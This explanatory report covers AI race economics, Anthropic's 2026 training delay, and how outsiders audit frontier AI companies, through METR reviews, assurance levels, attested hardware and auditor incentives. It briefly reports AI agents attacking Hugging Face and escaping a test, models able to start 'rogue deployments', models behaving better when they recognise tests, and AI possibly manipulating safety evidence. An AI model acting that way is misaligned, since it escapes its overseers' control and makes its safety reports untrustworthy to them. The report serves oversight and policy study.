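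In Anthropic's defence, Williams and Freund say that it's better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. Losing the pause promise worried them less than other changes because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the promise had always had an exception. But if well-informed readers didn't expect Anthropic to pause, the promise carried little information during the years when it helped the company's reputation. Williams and Freund also note that many people took it as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

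### Why more competitors may mean less care

Economists have begun to model the pressure that Anthropic described. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

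In a simplified race, each firm has a stronger reason to take resources away from safety when there are more competitors. Each firm spends 5 units on speed, and its chance of winning equals its share of all such spending. With two firms, one more unit raises a firm's chance from 50% to 54.5%, a relative gain of about 9%. With four firms, it raises the chance from 25% to 28.6%, a relative gain of about 14%.

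In the full model, an industry split among more firms moves faster and runs a greater risk of catastrophe. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

The model also supports a hopeful conclusion. If one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. In the simplified race, if one of two firms cuts its spending on speed from 5 units to 2, the other has less to gain by hurrying, because an extra unit raises its chance of winning from 71% to 75%, a relative improvement of only 5%.

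Verification could therefore be useful even if customers ignored it, because a developer could benefit from proving to its rivals that it had slowed down.

Competition may become more dangerous as AI companies' technologies become more alike. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are then more likely to release products too early. They also describe the opposite problem, in which companies hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

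### How much can one company's restraint achieve?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

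1. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.
2. Faster research leaves less time to learn how to make stronger models safe. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' stakes, but each company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.
3. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 8.3% corresponds to roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe.

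A month of delay is worthwhile to a company only if it removes at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π of danger. Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards (0.25%), κ is how strongly the contest rewards arriving early (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three companies, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that slowed every company equally, none would lose its place in the race, so a month of delay would need to remove only 0.25% to be worthwhile.

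| | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% at each company | 75% |
| One company restrains itself fully | 0.06% at that company, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% at each company | 6% |

Full restraint by one company provides 27% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a common rule would, calculated from unrounded figures. That rule would nearly halt research and lengthen the race from 18 months to 69. If the companies could delay by at most a year, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

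The rivals' response is less certain than it appears in the table. Near the starting point, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what a company keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is small. Gan's inputs fall exactly on the boundary between these cases. So a cautious company might make its rivals speed up, contrary to what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict.

If companies promised to do more safety research but not to slow down, their own responses would offset part of the benefit. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, each would respond to the lower danger by raising its research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still drop to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

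All of these inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of competition to produce that share. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

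Customers receive computing power in the model, but the companies' payoffs don't include revenue from them, so the model can't test whether buyers reward safety. Extending its numbers gives a rough estimate of how large the reward would have to be. If all three companies were moving at the common rule's pace, a company would gain about 2.7% of its expected stake by arriving a month earlier, after subtracting the extra danger to itself. For a stake of $1 trillion, customers would have to pay about $27 billion for each month of delay, which is more than Anthropic's $17 billion revenue for the whole third quarter.

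### People in a simulated race

Companies may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival technology companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

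A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, with a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback.

Neither of the researchers' main predictions held. People didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

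The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, so the following results are more tentative. The best predictor was the opponent's last move. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose with the player's lead.

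The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. Caution seemed to spread too, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. But the players risked only their own winnings, had no customers and couldn't make promises, so the experiment doesn't show whether a verified commitment would stop carelessness from spreading.

### Anthropic delays its next model

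On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no specific incident had prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend.

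Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees would move from making models more capable to safety work. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) described another measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The delay is about five times as long as the eight days for which Claude Fable 5.2 led the field, so Anthropic could miss its next chance to lead. But Anthropic could afford the wait better than a smaller rival could, because it kept its current models on sale and had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier.

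The delay is ambiguous as a costly signal. A careless company would lose the same six weeks, and a company whose next model was late for some other reason could call the delay a safety measure. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't know when its next model would otherwise have come out.

Checking the rest would require internal records. Planning documents and computing logs would show whether Anthropic had scheduled the training for November, personnel files would show who changed jobs, and usage logs would show whether the company waited 14 days. A false announcement is less likely because more than 100 employees would know whether their work had changed, and Anthropic's new shareholders could sue over a misleading statement.

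Anthropic wanted other developers to follow its example. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but supporting rules doesn't delay a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI had paused its own training in the summer, but that was after an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, rather than after a rival's example.

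The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a given level of capability. By that standard, Anthropic's delay may achieve little on its own, because a rival that keeps going could reach the same level first. Anthropic might still use the six weeks to make its model safer, which was the delay's stated purpose.

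The delay is some evidence against critics who thought Anthropic's warnings were empty. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, had said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't believe an earlier proposal from the company was "a genuine call to slow down". Giving up six weeks is a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, but it was a single, reversible decision rather than a standing commitment. After earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for something firmer in an interview with Fortune (2026): "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

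Amodei also asked for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The law would bind every company to much of the promise that Anthropic gave up in February, and his request answers the criticism that Anthropic wasn't pushing hard enough for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that a firm may also support common rules out of self-interest, because they relieve the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals.

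### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Without a law, companies could try to negotiate a common pace, but that is risky under American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If three developers agreed to withhold better models for six months, their customers would wait for improvements that competition would have brought sooner. Anthropic's delay doesn't raise this problem, because Anthropic decided alone.

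Antitrust law treats some agreements more leniently than others. Courts generally condemn price-fixing without weighing its benefits. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing models should therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to limit the pace of development. But Gan also cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings on safety standards planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

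Antitrust law thus leaves companies most free to make promises on their own, the kind that achieved about a quarter of the benefit in Gan's model. A statute that set the same limits for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. Without such a statute, each company could publish a promise to slow down if its rivals did, much as Anthropic's appendix does. These promises would work only if the companies could check one another's conduct, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its own conditions have been met.

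## What can an outsider check inside an AI company?

Developers rarely learn what happens inside a rival company, but an auditor can see a good deal if the company opens its records. In May 2026, METR, the research group that compared the companies' safety frameworks, reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report dated February. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the eight steps of an audit.

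| Step | What it settles | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the company says is true | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research is "very low" |
| Criteria | How the auditor will judge the claim | Is the information adequate, is the reasoning sound, and does METR agree? |
| Scope | What the audit covers | One section of the report, and no model more capable than Opus 4.6 |
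| Access | What the auditor may see | A non-public supplement and Anthropic's answers to questions |
| Evidence | What the auditor relies on | A survey of Anthropic's staff, METR's own tests and the model's record in public use |
| Finding | Whether the evidence supports the claim | METR agrees with the claim, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish it |
| Publication | What outsiders may read | The full review, which Anthropic could have vetoed |
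| Follow-up | What changes afterwards | Anthropic planned corrections, and METR wrote a second version of its review to reflect them |

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests of independent work had become too easy for its models. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. Employees who put the chance at 45% and at 1% would have given the same answer, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low.

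Five employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic's private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Someone with only the public report couldn't have found that error.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests supported it and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. Because Anthropic held a veto, the review was not a fully independent audit, which requires freedom to report bad findings. But Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review was never published.

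### Testing a model, checking a procedure and judging it

Testing a model shows what it can do, and checking a procedure shows whether the company did what its policy requires. Judging a procedure means asking whether the policy would keep people safe if the company followed it perfectly.

The lapses Anthropic reported from the first year of its scaling policy show that some failures take more expertise to assess than others. The company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. An auditor could establish that from two dates, but would learn almost nothing about safety. Some tests also omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as keeping the best of several attempts, and only an auditor who understands such tests would see why that matters. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts will succeed at least once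 in ten independent attempts 89% of the time, so a test that allows one attempt could badly understate the danger.

Anthropic's current policy requires a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the policy, this review will not focus on "substantive outcomes", so the company could receive a favourable result if its reports were punctual but based on poor tests.

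### A proposal for auditing whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed more ambitious audits that would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against outside standards. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

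The proposal covers whole companies because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped during a test. Auditors would therefore interview staff and see training processes, the inner workings of models, and records of governance and of how the company allocates computing power. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

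The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Access and scope | What an outsider could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mostly about one system | The system has certain properties, if the company told the truth | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
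| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at the company | How well the company manages its risks, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | At AAL-4, that the company did not deceive the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A determined company could still deceive its auditors at every level of auditing currently available. The proposal also acknowledges that there are too few qualified auditors, that companies need stronger reasons to hire them, and that audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". Its remedies include accreditation, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Several of its many authors work for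 organisations that already assess or certify AI, including METR and AIUC, so they would gain from wider auditing, though they have been open about how much remains to be invented.

### Outside review under Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's scaling policy contains one of the more detailed procedures for outside review. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and understand how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so a firm whose survival depends on work from AI companies wouldn't qualify. The policy bars anyone who has a financial interest or who is related to, romantically involved with or living with someone at Anthropic. The same rule applies to the reviewers' managers.

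Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive may already have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

In the reviewers' copy, Anthropic may redact only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. The public copy may also omit trade secrets, personal details and information that could help an attacker. The reviewers then comment on whether those redactions are reasonable and whether any are relevant to their disagreements with Anthropic. Readers of the public copy can therefore learn that a redacted passage matters, even though they can't read it.

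The policy's main weakness is that the company largely decides when a review is compulsory. A model must first cross the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic judges whether it has. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust must also judge that the public report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object. When *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed the August 2026 report, the trust hadn't used its own power to request a review of it.

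### What reviewers found in 2026

Anthropic has arranged outside reviews even when its policy did not require them. The table compares the terms of METR's reviews from May, October and November.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on automated research | The February report, a private supplement and written answers | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
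| October, on models acting against human intentions | Anthropic's internal August report alone | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| November, on the pace of research | The private August report, internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered deeper access.

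The November work went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked nor got to try unreleased models itself.

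This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in that report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

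METR had extensive access but did not produce a precise estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It thought the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable calculations gave 1.1 to 2.9.

Under Anthropic's policy, outside review can become compulsory if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. The policy and METR may measure from different starting points, but a range from 1.1 to 2.9 wouldn't establish whether the pace had doubled under either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

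METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers its main conclusions but not most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Deeper access made METR's opinion better informed but harder for readers to check. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

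Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The six METR staff can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's French news report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

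Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. It is right about the authority, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR could tell the public if it lost its access, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it couldn't stop a release.

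### Outside assessments at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have also given METR inside access, as part of a pilot with Anthropic and Meta described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR tested internal models, read the reasoning they wrote while working and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the main finding was that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents pursue their own aims without permission.

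According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the joint report. This made it easier for four rivals to take part, but it also let each company withhold non-public details that might have made it look worse than the others.

METR has also assessed individual OpenAI models, most recently GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Its earlier report on GPT-5 contained redactions. Sato, who works at METR, said these covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that they had no effect, but they do know what kind of material is missing.

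### Which promises can an outsider check?

The grades below assume a competent auditor with the access described.

| Promise | What an outsider would need | What would remain unknown | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report by a certain date | A calendar | Whether the report is accurate | Very |
| Run certain tests before release | Test records, model versions and interviews with staff | Whether the tests were demanding enough | Fairly |
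| Protect model weights from theft | Security records and permission to attempt a break-in | Whether a more capable attacker would succeed | Partly |
| Give computing power to safety research | Usage records and descriptions of the projects | Whether the work deserves to count as safety research | Partly |
| Hold back a dangerous model in future | Nothing would be enough until the situation arises | Whether the company would keep its word | Barely |

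Security tests are better at exposing weak defences than at confirming strong ones. A hired team that steals the model weights has proved the defences inadequate, but if the team fails, a foreign government with more people and time might still succeed.

The meaning of a promise about computing power depends heavily on its wording. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips makes that promise and later owns a million. The 20,000 chips it promised are now only 2% of its total, although many people would remember the promise as 20%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the OpenAI team never received anything close to its share. An auditor with usage records could have confirmed or refuted that report within days, but would have struggled to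 say which projects counted as safety work, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

Until a company has to decide whether to hold back a model, an auditor can check only its preparations, such as whether someone has clear authority to stop a release. Anthropic's former promise to pause shows how little that might reveal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the staff member who led the policy's rewriting said that Anthropic had always been able to revise it, and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". An auditor who read the old policy closely could have reported that Anthropic was able to revise its promise, but not whether it would.

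### Who can change the structure?

Companies also try to make restraint more likely by giving power to people who don't profit from sales. An outsider can check such a structure by reading the documents that create it and finding out who can amend them.

Anthropic's board must consult a trust about changes to the scaling policy, but the trust cannot veto them. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose the changes, and the company doesn't have to publish them until the day they take effect, so it can rewrite the policy quickly.

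The trust itself is harder to examine. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous critique on anthropiclies.vercel.app, complained that the trust agreement was not public. American companies must file their charter and bylaws with a prospectus, so investors can now read at least those rules. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which suggests that something similar is still possible.

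When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. OpenAI made these commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who both published the terms. OpenAI would risk action by either state if it abandoned the commitments, so the structure is harder to change than an ordinary company policy.

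Most of the foundation's directors initially also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree. Outsiders can read that the committee has the power to stop a release, but they would need the minutes of its meetings to find out whether it has ever seriously considered doing so.

### What signed logs and attested hardware can prove

Some technical tools, such as a signed log, could reduce how much an auditor has to take on trust. Each time the company tests a model, a computer records the time, the model version and the score. It then calculates a short digital fingerprint from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, and signs the result with a secret key. If the company later changed a score, that entry's fingerprint and every later one would no longer match. An auditor who had kept a copy of last week's fingerprint would notice the mismatch.

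The log can't show that the score was correct in the first place, or that staff ran a test on a different computer and never recorded it.

Attested hardware gives evidence about which software a computer is running. As the computer starts, a chip takes a fingerprint of the software and signs that fingerprint with a key that the computer's owner can't copy. An outsider can then check remotely whether it matches the fingerprint of the approved software.

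Apple introduced a system of this kind in 2024. Private Cloud Compute is a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that the servers use personal data only to answer the request, that they don't keep it afterwards and that Apple's own staff can't read it. Several steps make the promise checkable:

1. Apple publishes the fingerprint of every version of the server software in a public log, from which it can't remove entries unnoticed.
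2. It releases the software for outside researchers to inspect, and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.
3. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the signed fingerprints of the available servers against the log.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

If Apple secretly installed a version of its server software that copied people's requests, iPhones wouldn't send requests to servers running it because its fingerprint wouldn't be in the log. If Apple added that version to the log, researchers could find the copying.

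The system still requires some trust in Apple, which designs both the chips and the software. Apple takes detailed images of the components before it seals each server, and an outside observer monitors later checks. Researchers could also miss a flaw in the software. Even if everything works, attestation doesn't show that the AI's answers are accurate or that Apple tested the model well.

A frontier developer could use the same method to prove to a hospital which version of a model handles its patient records. The hospital would know immediately if a supplier replaced the version that an auditor had tested. But attestation wouldn't reveal a more dangerous model being trained on other machines. Attested chips could count the hours spent on a project, but they couldn't show whether it was safety research.

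### Why a thorough audit can still miss the danger

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep secrets, and giving outsiders access creates more ways for those secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Without access, however, outsiders may not even know what to ask for. In a follow-up letter about three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, the Office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not fully answered his questions. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, but Casar still wanted to know which models and what period those runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The answers matter because three incidents in a complete record would mean something quite different from three in a selected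 sample.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings should lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. METR's November review of Anthropic's August report appeared 113 days after the date on which the report was based. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 during that time and Fable 5.2 four days after the review. A buyer could have used the review to judge how well Anthropic assesses risk, but not to judge the model then on sale.

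The tests are immature. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish between its strongest models. The same report disclosed that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who relied on the company's description of those filters would also have missed the gap.

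Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. A model might learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

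Auditors can partly reduce this problem by studying records of real work, where the model is less likely to treat a task as a test. But AI systems increasingly help to produce and analyse those records. Anthropic's policy says that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, assessors must consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. A signed log wouldn't solve that problem, because it would also preserve any false entry a model had written.

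## Can an auditor paid by the company be trusted?

An auditor with access to accurate records still needs a reason to report what it finds. In most audits, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. A damning report could cost it $10 million in fees. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that costs the firm $50 million in other business, leniency costs only $5 million on average, so the firm has a financial reason to be lenient even if the developer never offers a bribe.

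A reviewer who works for free may still depend on the company for access. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, so Anthropic could decline to invite it back after a harsh report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required many of its most polluting factories to have a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory hires a private firm to measure its pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors from getting too close to the factories. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

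*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules weren't enough. Factories paid about $480 for an audit that would typically cost about $800 to do properly, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new terms for two years:

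1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the researchers had raised money for.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

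Towards the end, engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Factory chooses and pays | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

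The new terms cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new terms at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories with the new terms. The improvement therefore came from the terms, not from more honest auditors. An AI company that hires a reputable auditor has not removed the conflict of interest.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the factories with the new terms, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. On one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a legal limit of 30. The estimate roughly halves if the most extreme readings count for less, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

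Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator acted on them. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories.

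The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect. The researchers also argue that the changes support one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. And if factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win clients through a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks.

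Repeat checks would be fairly easy to adopt for AI tests that produce a score. If an auditor ran 500 tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a second laboratory could repeat 100 of them, chosen at random, on the same version of the model. Repeat checks would work much less well for a judgement such as "the risk of catastrophe is very low", because two honest reviewers could disagree.

### Credit ratings before 2008

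Companies and banks that sell bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely investors are to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities could take each deal to whichever agency offered the best rating. A US government commission found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

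Poor forecasts of house prices explain part of that failure, but who paid the agencies probably mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by bond sellers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by bond sellers had more business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general and the rating agencies agreed that banks must pay up front. A bank could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked a rating, but it could still take its next deal to another agency.

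### The White House accord

The White House accord also lets AI companies choose who assesses them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 White House commitments, and neither did any Chinese developer.

The text fills one page and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The layers are:

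1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems;
2. an internal team that deals with the risks these controls reveal;
3. outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the findings and the company's response.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, because staff who find a problem need someone above the executives to tell. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the committee consists of the company's own directors, and the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism. The accord also sets no limit on the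 speed of development, which is why Gan's model predicted that it would not slow the race.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment | What a company could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Decide for itself how many people and how much authority the team gets |
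| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Choose a lenient one and show it very little |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Set a slow timetable |
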